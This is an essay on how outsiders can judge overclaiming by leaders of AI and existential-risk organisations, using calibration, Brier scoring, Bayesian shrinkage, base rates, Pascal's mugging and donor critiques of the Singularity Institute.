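# Hype and overclaiming by leaders of AI and existential-risk organisations, and how outsiders assess it

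## What counts as overclaiming and who is in a position to judge it

Leaders of artificial intelligence companies, and of non-profit groups that study threats to human survival, have told the public that AI may transform or end human life, that this may happen soon, and that their own organisation is the right one to deal with it. Donors, legislators and newspaper readers have to decide how much of this to believe, usually without the means to check it. Before ChatGPT existed, donors and critics had already argued over how far to believe the Singularity Institute, a non-profit founded in 2000 around the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some of the claims proved exaggerated, and sceptics wrongly dismissed others.

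Leaders often make four kinds of claim in one breath, and each needs its own evidence:

- A *stakes claim* concerns how much depends on a technology or project: "Whether humanity survives this century depends on how we build AI."
- A *capability claim* concerns what an existing system can do: "Our current model writes software as well as a professional engineer."
- A *timeline forecast* attaches a date to a capability or event: "AI will match people at most office work by the end of 2028."
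- An *authority claim* concerns who is fit to judge or solve the problem: "No other laboratory is careful enough to build this safely."

A good demonstration of a coding system supports a claim about what the system can do. It gives much less support to a prediction of when future advances will arrive, and almost none to the idea that the system's makers should be in charge.

Overclaiming means making a claim that is larger or more confident than the speaker's evidence supports. Someone who tosses a coin and announces that it will certainly rain tomorrow has overclaimed, even if it does rain. A meteorologist who uses good data to forecast a 70% chance of rain has made an honest forecast, even if the day stays dry. Overclaiming differs from lying because people who overclaim often believe what they say, whereas a liar asserts what he believes to be false. It also differs from simple error,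 since a careful researcher with a faulty instrument can be wrong without being overconfident.

### Hype, alarmism and the cost of being wrong

The philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, distinguishes hype in science from scientific misconduct. Misconduct generally involves a deliberate falsehood. Her example is the blood-testing company Theranos, which fabricated claims about what its technology could do. Hype can occur without any false statement. In 2016 Stanford researchers reported a trial of stem-cell therapy in eighteen stroke patients, which could test whether the treatment was safe but not whether it worked. Six of the patients suffered serious adverse effects. A *Washington Post* headline called the researchers "stunned", and the lead author, while warning against overselling, described a 71-year-old wheelchair user walking again. A reader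 could easily conclude that the therapy worked.

Intemann defines hype as exaggerating the benefits of a science or technology, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides risks or invites conclusions the evidence does not warrant, even if only by omission. She calls the pessimistic counterpart alarmism, which would include exaggerated warnings of extinction. The two are hard to separate with AI, because a warning that a product could end the world also promotes the product as powerful. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel named this pattern criti-hype.

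Every prediction goes somewhat beyond its evidence, so Intemann has to say when exaggeration becomes inappropriate. Her answer depends on two value judgments. The first is about what a given audience needs. Expert reviewers can check the promises in a grant proposal for themselves, so a little enthusiasm does them no great harm, but most of the public cannot check such promises. The second is about how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of a mistake. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found that BPA, a chemical in plastics, had leached out of her laboratory's cages and water bottles and damaged the eggs of her mice. She campaigned against it, partly because manufacturers also used it in baby bottles, and industry representatives called her an alarmist. Intemann thinks Hunt's conduct was defensible because limited evidence can be reason enough to sound the alarm when infants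 may be harmed.

Someone who warns of extinction from AI can offer the same defence, but it justifies a course of action better than it justifies a probability estimate. Hunt would be overclaiming by reporting the danger of BPA as proven because so much was at stake, but not by saying that the evidence from mice was thin and that BPA should come out of baby bottles anyway. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes this kind of dispute among people who study threats to human survival. Some scholars want scoring rules that punish underestimates of such threats more heavily than overestimates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want forecasters to give policymakers their honest probabilities, and any extra weight on catastrophe to be applied in the decision that follows. They call inflating the forecasts a "dangerously credibility-corrosive game". The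 definition of overclaiming given above follows them, and departs a little from Intemann, in holding that high stakes can justify acting on weak evidence but do not make the evidence stronger.

Intemann also doubts that anyone can detect hype by counting how often a text mentions benefits and risks. In one such count, 61.4% of North American press articles on the gene-editing technique CRISPR discussed risks or uncertainties, and the researchers took this as a sign of balance. But many of those articles discussed designer babies, a remote prospect, when unintended edits were the more pressing concern. By the same reasoning, a speech about AI that is half warnings may still overclaim throughout.

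### Calibration and the Brier score

A single forecast is rarely enough to show overclaiming, because even well-founded forecasts made with 90% confidence are wrong one time in ten. A set of forecasts is better evidence, because outsiders can check whether the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, about nine in ten of the things they call 90% likely will happen.

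Glenn Brier, then at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the standard measure of forecast accuracy in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The version now common is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original version doubles these scores for yes-or-no questions.

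Suppose a company head makes ten predictions at 90% confidence and six come true. Six forecasts miss by 0.1 and four miss by 0.9, so the average squared error is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33, where lower is better. Saying 60% each time would have scored (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. The company head was right more often than not, but still scored worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get, with no knowledge, by saying 50% each time.

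In general, if events happen with frequency *p* and the forecaster always says *q*, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². In the example, the first term is 0.24, which comes from not knowing which six predictions would come true, and the second is 0.09, which comes from having said 90%. The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Brier wrote that a forecaster who states only certainties without the skill to back them is "fooling nobody but himself". Professionals can be overconfident too. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only about half the time when the stated probability was 80% or more.

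### Why extinction forecasts escape ordinary scoring

If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score forecasts of extinction. If it survives to 2100, the scores will come too late to inform decisions now, and they will barely distinguish forecasters who all expected survival. A forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance would have a Brier score of 0.01, and one who gave it a 1% chance would have a score of 0.0001.

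Outsiders usually fall back on a forecaster's record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that this record does not carry over. Someone with a good record on elections who predicted an alien landing within the year would persuade nobody, because the subjects are too different, and they think extinction from AI is about as different from anything forecasters have practised on. They also argue that a record can hide a tendency to overestimate small risks. In their example, forecaster F knows and states the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only about one question in a hundred. Being 95% sure of seeing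 F outscore G would take on the order of a trillion forecasts under Brier's rule, or a hundred million under the logarithmic rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.

Those totals apply if F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough, which is still more than anyone will ever answer. Also, under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who habitually overstates rare dangers may never be detected.

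Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that numbers are still better than phrases such as "very unlikely", which people read in very different ways, and that they show how opinion shifts as news arrives. Her example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Metaculus community put the probability of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". This is good evidence for putting probabilities on events that seem to have no close precedent. But the invasion forecast could be checked within weeks, which is never possible for a forecast of extinction.

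Some researchers have tried to score forecasts without waiting for outcomes. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say, which can be checked immediately. On questions with real answers, these people were as accurate as those scored on outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls the results very promising but adds that the set-up was closer to a related method. A second study covered outcomes that nobody can observe, so it could demonstrate the procedure but not test its accuracy.

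A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity used the same idea. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports results for superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Those in the top fifth at predicting others' views put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, against 7% for those in the bottom fifth. For subject experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Those who best understood the other side may have worried less. Another possibility is that people with extreme estimates predicted the crowd badly because they assumed others thought roughly as they did. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that agreement does not establish truth, since two teams may share a misconception. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that after four months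 of discussion neither specialists nor superforecasters had materially moved the other side.

### The parts that can be scored

A leader who expects catastrophe this century presumably expects certain events to come first, and those can be given dates. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their minds about extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precisely defined questions. One resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or cause one of several comparable harms. Eight forecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their minds, allowing for how likely that answer was. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most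 popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

Even the best question, about large-scale deaths from AI and an ineffectual response, would remove only about 6% of these forecasters' uncertainty about extinction. A popular question about machines matching human intelligence would remove 0.14%. There were only eight forecasters, and they leaned sceptical, but if they are roughly right, a leader's excellent record on near-term AI progress is little evidence for their claim about extinction.

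Predictions with a date also need fixed definitions. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

When a forecast states its mechanism, outsiders can inspect that mechanism long before any outcome. Estimates of the danger from asteroids are credible because the evidence behind each part is credible. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would ruin agriculture. Outsiders can also examine each part of AI forecasts that start from the computing power of the human brain, although Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far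 more tenuous and note that these forecasts leave out the question of losing control.

Probabilities attached to a mechanism must also be consistent with each other. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack came. Anyone can work out without waiting until 2100 that these numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of arriving at one in a thousand already contributes one in a hundred thousand, ten times the sceptic's starting figure.

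Capability claims are the easiest to test, since the system exists and someone other than its maker can try it, given access.

### What each outsider can see

Unequal access to evidence matters most for capability claims. A company head may have watched an unreleased model do things that no outsider has seen, so a statement that looks overclaimed from outside may rest on good private evidence. Such access does much less to support extinction claims. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament, including AI experts, gave for their estimates, and found ordinary speculation with no special models or evidence to support it.

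Donors can ask for budgets, plans and private meetings, and can compare last year's promises with this year's results. However, they see mainly what the applicant chooses to show them, and many cannot follow the technical argument. Rival researchers can follow it and try to reproduce published results, but they usually have no access to unreleased systems and may have a financial or reputational stake in the answer. Forecasters have scored records and tend to ask for the base rate, meaning how often claims of a given kind have turned out true, but they usually know no more about a company's internal work than newspapers report.

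Journalists can find former employees and compare a leader's old statements with the new ones. But they seldom run tests themselves, and they depend on the people they cover for interviews. Regulators may be the only ones who can compel documents and testimony, where the law allows it, but they need technical staff to interpret them.

The public sees the finished statement, along with the speaker's title and confidence. Intemann argues that exaggeration is most likely to go unnoticed by this audience, especially when it fits what people already want to believe. A few studies have found that audiences think they can recognise hype and disregard it. Intemann thinks hype does harm even if they can, because people who catch a speaker exaggerating have good reason to distrust the speaker's later claims, including sound ones.

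## How far theory says a dramatic claim should be discounted

Outsiders who cannot check a claim usually have some idea of how similar claims have turned out and how reliable this one is. They can combine the two using a method from probability theory called shrinkage, which moves an estimate towards what they expected beforehand, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable.

The website BeerAdvocate ranks beers by treating each one as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars, so a beer with three five-star reviews gets about 3.97 and a beer with a hundred gets about 4.88. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this example in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was writing against donors who multiply a string of rough guesses and give to whichever charity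 comes out highest. Some of them had told him that charities working against human extinction must be the best, because the stakes are so large that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

### Shrinking a claimed value

Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. In the post, Karnofsky uses ordinary values for simplicity but notes that the same analysis applies to their logarithms, which suit very large claims better.

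Suppose a typical project scores 0, and each tenfold increase in value adds 1 to the score, so a project worth a million times the typical one scores 6. Before hearing any claims, a donor expects scores to follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under this expectation, called the donor's prior, about two-thirds of projects are within a factor of ten of the typical one. The head of a project then claims a score of *x*, which is the true score plus an error. The error follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*.

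By Bayes's rule, the probability of a true score *v*, given the claim, is proportional to the prior probability of *v* times the probability of hearing *x* if *v* is true:

exp(−*v*²/2) × exp(−(*x* − *v*)²/2*s*²)

This is another bell curve, and it peaks where *v* = (*x* − *v*)/*s*², which rearranges to *v* = *x*/(1 + *s*²). The results below are for a claimed score of 6, with values given as multiples of the typical project's.

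| Standard deviation of the error (*s*) | Adjusted score | Median value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1,000 | about 3,800 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 16 | about 130 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 1.7 | about 22 |

An error of 2 orders of magnitude is easy to reach. Multiplying four independent guesses, each with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, produces a standard deviation that large.

The expected value is higher than the median because the scores are logarithms. If a project is equally likely to score 2 or 4, the midpoint is 3, which means a value of 1,000, but the average of 100 and 10,000 is 5,050. For the same reason, a project the donor has heard nothing about has a median value of 1 and an expected value of about 14. So when *s* is 5, a claim that a project is worth a million times the typical one raises its expected value only from 14 to 22.

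The formula assumes the donor knows how large the error tends to be, and that the claim is as likely to be too low as too high. The second assumption favours anyone who is raising money. If people in the claimant's position usually exaggerate tenfold, the donor should subtract 1 from the score before shrinking it. This lowers the 3 in the first row to 2.5.

### When a bigger claim is a worse one

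Karnofsky also considered claims so rough that the true value could easily be zero or twice the stated figure. For these, he measured value directly, in standard deviations of the prior, and set the error equal to the claim *X*, which gives an adjusted value of *X*/(1 + *X*²). A claim of 1 is adjusted to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Above 1, a larger claim should therefore lower the listener's estimate of what the speaker has to offer.

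The philosopher Toby Ord doubted that errors grow that fast. He suggested, among other possibilities, that they grow with the square root of *X*, in which case the adjusted value is *X*/(1 + *X*), which keeps rising towards 1. Karnofsky replied that when estimates are rough, the chance that the project has only ordinary value stays about the same however large the number is, and that this requires the error to grow in proportion to the claim. Another reader objected that a prior already includes one's suspicion of high values, so enlarging the error counts that suspicion twice. Karnofsky's assumption seems reasonable for a number that the speaker could have made ten times larger without more work, but much less reasonable for one built up from measurements.

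In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a follow-up from later in 2011, Karnofsky supposed that a donor obtains several equally rough estimates that all agree. One estimate can never leave more than 0.5 after discounting, however large its claim, but four can leave up to 1 and a hundred up to 5. The estimates have to be independent, though, and Karnofsky thought formal estimates rarely are, because they tend to share data and simplifying assumptions. If ten company heads extend the same trend line to the same date, their forecasts together provide little more evidence than one.

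### Priors with heavier tails

These discounts depend heavily on the shape of the prior. Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, pointed out in reply to Karnofsky that under a normal distribution, the chance of a value more than four standard deviations above the median is one in tens of thousands, and the chance of a value more than seven above is one in hundreds of billions. Someone who applied such a prior directly to lives saved could never accept that any charity was a hundred times as good as one that already beats 90% of the others, because a hoax or a mistake would always be a more likely explanation for the evidence. Yet smallpox vaccination and Norman Borlaug's work on high-yield crops did vastly more good than typical projects.

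Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior on lives saved was unreasonable but thought a normal prior on the logarithm of lives saved, like the one in the table, was defensible. Ord thought that even this prior gave enormous successes too low a probability.

A heavier-tailed prior discounts very large claims much less. Suppose each tenfold increase in value is ten times rarer, however high the value. With an error of 1, the adjustment then subtracts about 2.3 from any high score, which divides the claimed value by about 200. The prior in the table instead halves the score, so it divides a claim of a million by a thousand and a claim of a trillion by a million. For the largest claims, two careful people who agree about the quality of the evidence can therefore reach estimates thousands of times apart, because they disagree about how often people achieve as much as Borlaug did.

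### The optimizer's curse

The donor so far has heard one claim, but in practice donors and journalists hear many and pay attention to the most impressive, which adds a bias even if every speaker is honest. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a standard illustration, in which every option is really worth 0 and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of three options will appear to be worth about 0.85, and the best-looking of thirty about 2. For ten options the figure is about 1.5, which on the powers-of-ten scale used above would make an ordinary project look more than thirty times as good as it is.

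One of Muehlhauser's readers turned this into a game with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is correctly labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. In his run, those labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. A player who trusts the labels picks the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, five fewer than the first box holds.

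Shrinking each estimate before choosing removes the bias, provided the prior is right. If all the estimates are equally unreliable and share the same prior, they all move towards the prior's average but stay in the same order, so the donor makes the same choice and is less disappointed by it. The choice changes when some estimates are more reliable than others, as with the boxes. The public probably encounters predictions about AI much as the player encounters the boxes, since a forecast of upheaval within two years makes a better headline than one of gradual change.

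### Whether anyone can carry out the adjustment

In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a former GiveWell analyst who was mainly responsible for its cost-effectiveness models for most of two and a half years argues that using a prior to correct for the optimizer's curse is usually unworkable. An organisation can calculate a prior if it has long records of what it expected from its projects and what they delivered. Most philanthropists have no such records, and for new causes nobody could have collected them. Treating all outcomes as equally likely does not help, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". To show how unreliable such numbers are, the analyst estimates the chance that someone will build a computer emulation of a whole human brain within the analyst's lifetime, answering first 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromising on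 1 in 1,000.

David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, calculated how much depends on such guesses. Suppose a charity that saves a life for $100 is better than 95% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, a typical charity saves a life for about $260, and the $100 claim is unremarkable. If they differ by a factor of ten thousand, a typical charity spends about $4,500 to save a life, and the same claim is extraordinary.

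Karnofsky did not expect donors to use the formula. He thought his intuition drew on more information than he could write down, and that a formal prior might make his judgment worse. The former analyst replies that anyone who really has a prior can draw it and do the calculation, and that Karnofsky is recommending ordinary critical thinking under a mathematical name. Amodei took a similar view in the comments, writing that the adjustment was meant to show that the raw estimates mislead, that using it for precise calculation was much harder, and that the language of expected value has a "dangerously seductive quality". He was answering Jonah Sinick, who wanted to keep explicit calculation because projects may differ in value by many powers of ten, and intuition often misses such differences.

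GiveWell has since settled on something in between. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* explains that staff adjust the most important inputs, for example by moving the measured effect of vitamin A supplements closer to what they find plausible. Its *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* adds that donors should be slower to act when they are less sure of the reasoning behind a probability, even after adjusting the probability itself. A claim that one laboratory will decide the fate of humanity comes with no measured effect to adjust, so shrinkage can show that the claim needs a large discount but not how large. Karnofsky's rules of thumb are probably more useful here. He asks for more evidence when someone wants more from him, and he gives most weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of argument support.

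### Base rates and the people who claim to be decisive

Authority claims are often simpler to handle, because they are either true or false and many people have made them. Suppose a million people in history have each claimed to be decisive for humanity's future, and 1 in 10,000 were right. That makes 100 who were right and 999,900 who were wrong. Suppose also that everyone who was right had produced brilliant early work, but only 1% of those who were wrong had, so that such work is evidence favouring the claim 100 to 1. Then 100 people with this evidence were right and 9,999 were wrong. The chance that a claimant with this evidence is right is 100 in 10,099, or about 1%.

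The figure of 1 in 10,000 is invented, and nobody has measured the real rate. A narrower group, such as people who claimed to be decisive and also ran a well-funded laboratory in the relevant field, would probably have a higher base rate. But the calculation shows how a listener can be impressed by someone and still be right to disbelieve them.

In 2010 a pseudonymous critic applied this kind of reasoning to Eliezer Yudkowsky on Less Wrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded. The post, *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, examined the claim that giving to the Singularity Institute was the most cost-effective way to reduce existential risk. It argued that the modern world is too complicated for anyone to have good reason to think themselves the most important person in history, unless they have already visibly changed humanity's fate. After a reader pointed to an essay in which Yudkowsky doubted his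 own abilities, the critic became much less confident that Yudkowsky saw himself that way. In 2014 the critic expressed regret for the post's tone and added that its criticisms no longer applied to the organisation.

Yudkowsky asked whether the argument meant that no one may ever believe they are saving the world. He objected to ruling out a conclusion because of the kind of person who would believe it, and then deciding factual questions on that basis, such as how dangerous AI is and who is working on the problem. He said each question should be judged on its own evidence. Another participant argued similarly that if Yudkowsky were the main person behind a project to deflect asteroids, nobody would find it odd for him to say he was trying to save the world, because everyone accepts that asteroids have caused mass extinctions. The case for danger from AI rested on a long chain of less familiar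 premises, and the participant thought people should be arguing about those.

The critic then put the chance of Yudkowsky succeeding in playing a critical role in his project to build a safe, "friendly" AI at less than one in a billion. A commenter replied with a rough model of his own that made it at least 1 in 10,000. Even someone who was 90% sure of the critic's figure and gave the rough model only 10% weight would have to say

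0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/100,000

which is ten thousand times the critic's number. To stay below one in a billion, the critic would have had to give the model a weight of less than 1 in 100,000, and few people can be that sure a stranger's estimate is worthless.

Someone else in the discussion illustrated how extreme such a number is by imagining a machine that prints only 1s if a certain religion is true, and 0s and 1s at random if it is false. Thirty 1s in a row would favour the religion by about a billion to one, so anyone who would be convinced by then cannot have started from a probability far below one in a billion. A reply pointed out that if there are a trillion variants of the religion and somebody tests one at random, thirty 1s are about a thousand times more likely to be a fluke than a sign of having picked the true one.

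Yudkowsky was right that no conclusion should be ruled out in advance, and using base rates does not rule any out. In the example above, a second piece of independent evidence as strong as the first would raise the chance from 1% to about 50%. The critic's rule, read literally, would have kept it near zero until after the world had been saved. But the commenter's arithmetic does not make Yudkowsky's importance likely either, because the estimate starts tiny and is still tiny after the adjustment.

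### Flawed arguments for small probabilities

The commenter's arithmetic follows the same pattern as an argument that Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about dangers that experts consider extremely unlikely. They were interested in safety assessments such as those for particle colliders. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

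P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the chance of both is one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure of one in a billion, so the reported figure has almost no effect on the overall estimate.

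This is a strong objection to anyone who dismisses extinction from AI by giving it an extremely small probability. It is weaker as an argument for the danger, because the conclusion depends on the probability one falls back on if the argument fails. Karnofsky complained in the comments on the GiveWell post that such reasoning can make aggressive claims look conservative. A donor who is 99.99% sure that a calculation is wrong may feel very cautious, but still multiplies its result by the remaining 0.01%, so a fundraiser can offset that caution by making the result ten thousand times larger.

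### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. In a story by Nick Bostrom, an unarmed stranger persuades the philosopher Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. Russell (2022) continues the story with numbers in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at one in ten quadrillion and values his wallet at one happy day. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days to him, so he thinks it is an excellent bargain. However small a probability Pascal names, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to outweigh it.

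Under Karnofsky's formula, *X*/(1 + *X*²), a threat to harm a hundred people deserves less attention than a threat to harm one if the error grows with the promise. Russell instead considers Pascal's own errors in judging tiny probabilities. Suppose that half of all muggers have a one in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a one in 10²⁰ chance, and that Pascal cannot tell them apart. Each mugger offers a reward that seems to be worth 1.5 wallets at the probability Pascal assigns. When Pascal says one in 10¹⁶, the offer is really worth about 0.75 wallets, so he should have resolved beforehand to refuse it. When he says one in 10²⁰, the mugger has to promise far more, and the offer is really worth over 7,500 wallets. If Pascal allows for his own errors, he will therefore pay the mugger who seems less likely to be honest and refuse the other.

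Russell concludes that correcting for error changes how large a promise must be to work, but that some promises will still work. He also finds a practical reason for caution. If people are as likely to guess a small probability ten times too high as ten times too low, their estimates will be too high on average, because the high misses are larger. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is nearly four times the middle value. His characters imagine future donors choosing between nets that ward off fever and machines that might benefit far more people. These donors may overrate the machines even though nobody is trying to rob them.

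The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more drastic solution, which Yudkowsky later called the leverage penalty. At most a small fraction of people can be in a position to decide the fate of *N* others, so the prior probability of a claim that puts someone in that position should be divided by something like *N*. A mugger who threatens a trillion people is then a trillion times less believable than one who threatens a single person, and gains nothing by the larger threat. This is the base-rate argument again, with the base rate set by the size of the claim.

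Yudkowsky argued in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that the numbers in these stories can be so large that no evidence a human brain could take in would outweigh the penalty. Even if the mugger tore open the sky and displayed his powers, a person with such a prior would have to insist that it was almost certainly a trick. Yudkowsky thought something must be wrong with a rule that prevents people from learning from what they see.

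Shulman had made much the same objection to Karnofsky's prior in 2011, with an example closer to real policy. Astronomers found and tracked 90% of the asteroids big enough to cause another extinction like that of the dinosaurs, for a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades. If humanity goes on to have an enormous future, that money may have been immensely effective. A prior on which no donation can be immensely effective therefore implies that humanity will have no such future, and Shulman found it absurd that a view about charities could prove this by reasoning alone. The penalty is safer when the numbers are large but not enormous. The claim that a founder's decisions would affect eight billion people would start with a probability of about one in eight billion, and strong evidence could overcome that. Thirty-three 1s in a row from the machine described above would be enough.

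Few leaders argue like Pascal's mugger. Karnofsky acknowledged that Yudkowsky seemed to reject the argument that any imaginable probability is enough when the stakes are high. People who put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more are making an ordinary probability claim, and outsiders can ask what evidence supports it without deciding how to treat odds of one in a quadrillion. The comparison with the mugger is fair only when a speaker who has lost the argument about probability falls back on the size of the stakes.

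### How much to defer to other people

All of these methods need a starting point, and many outsiders take theirs from experts. The physician Gregory Lewis defends this habit in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017), arguing that people should weigh everyone's opinion by how reliable that person is on the question, and give their own no extra weight because it is theirs. Suppose a laboratory head puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and nine equally well-informed colleagues each say 5%. A simple average is 9.5%. On this view, the laboratory head should adopt that figure too, since from outside there is no reason to think he is the one who is right. He may still report that the arguments look stronger to him, as long as he separates that impression from what he believes after taking his colleagues' views into account.

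Yudkowsky attacked this view in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He accepts deference in a few settings, most clearly on the short-term price of a heavily traded share. Anyone who knew better than the market could make a fortune by trading, and the trades would correct the price. Most institutions have no such mechanism. People who know better than a hospital's doctors cannot earn millions by stepping in and saving more patients, so the doctors' mistakes can last. He also thinks much of modesty's appeal comes from fear of public failure and resentment of people who claim more status than others think they deserve. He advises people to test their abilities wherever they can do so easily. He cites Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which found that a leading trait of the best forecasters was believing it is possible to do better than others and working to do so.

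The argument about markets seems right but incomplete. Nobody can get rich by correctly predicting extinction, so an expert consensus that underestimates the danger could survive for a long time. An exaggerated estimate could too, particularly in a small community where donors and researchers already agree. Tetlock's forecasters also support Yudkowsky's case less than they appear to. Outsiders trust them because they were scored on hundreds of questions, and many people with equal faith in their own judgment would have scored badly. Leaders who disagree with the consensus about what AI will do next year can earn trust in the same way. There is no easy way to test predictions of extinction, so modesty is the more sensible default for someone who cannot follow the technical argument.

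Even then, applying Lewis's rule requires deciding whom to count. The specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament remained far apart, so a modest outsider would get a different number from each group. Deciding how much weight one dissenter deserves is no easier. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* tried to do this for Yudkowsky using his forecasting record. After a long public discussion, its author wrote that a second version should either defend more explicitly the overall claim about how much to defer to him or leave it out.

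## Case assessments of existential-risk organisations by donors and critics

Outsiders who are unsure whom to defer to can closely examine one organisation's claims, track record and responses to criticism. Donors and critics did this several times with the Singularity Institute between 2010 and 2019. Some later explained what they had got wrong, so readers can check the assessors as well as the organisation.

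By June 2010, Karnofsky had written in a short post for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He also wrote that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. His judgment of AI concerns a stakes claim and his judgment of the Institute an authority claim, and he kept the two apart in his later assessments.

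### A critic argues that the Institute does harm

Multifoliaterose, the pseudonymous critic who questioned Yudkowsky's importance on Less Wrong, had opened the series in August 2010 with a different complaint, which applied whether or not the Institute was right about AI. The critic argued that people who talk about existential risk win others over only if they are believable. In the critic's view, when a speaker makes a claim that listeners cannot believe, they think less of both the speaker and the cause, especially if the claim sounds like a bid for status. The damage then spreads to people who never heard the claim, because they do not want to be associated with a disreputable subject.

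The critic's main example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite hit him, his colleague Michael Vassar would take over "taking responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety", and another colleague would have the job of recognising a second Yudkowsky if one turned up. Listeners could easily take this to mean that his work was worth more to humanity than almost anyone else's, and they had no way to check whether that was true. The critic, then a graduate student in mathematics, had met many clever people who might have taken existential risk seriously, and most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible.

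The critic concluded from this that donations to the Institute probably made extinction more likely. The critic argued that donors should withhold their money and tell the Institute they would give only if its staff took care not to make claims that people found not credible.

Carl Shulman accepted that the Institute had done the cause some harm but thought its overall effect on public interest in existential risk was positive. The critic granted that reasonable people could disagree about this, but thought conditional giving was the better policy even if Shulman was right. The critic understood Vassar to have replied, in their correspondence, that people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be much use anyway, and invited him to correct this if it was wrong. An organisation that did reason this way would dismiss people's disbelief instead of learning from it.

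Both sides had weak evidence. The critic relied on acquaintances, and could not know whether they would have cared about extinction if they had never heard of Yudkowsky. Shulman's judgment was also an impression. The critic then guessed at Yudkowsky's psychology, partly from a poll of Less Wrong readers, which is no basis for diagnosing anyone. This guess was odd to include in a post that faulted someone for unverifiable claims.

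### The critic's corrections

A month later, *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* (2010) listed eight mistakes the critic had made. Some were matters of courtesy, such as starting the series during the Singularity Summit, the Institute's conference, when its staff were too busy to reply. The most serious was not showing the drafts to anyone who supported the Institute. In long conversations with Shulman, then a visiting fellow there, the critic learned about some of the Institute's useful activities for the first time and discovered misreadings that had made some of its policies look worse.

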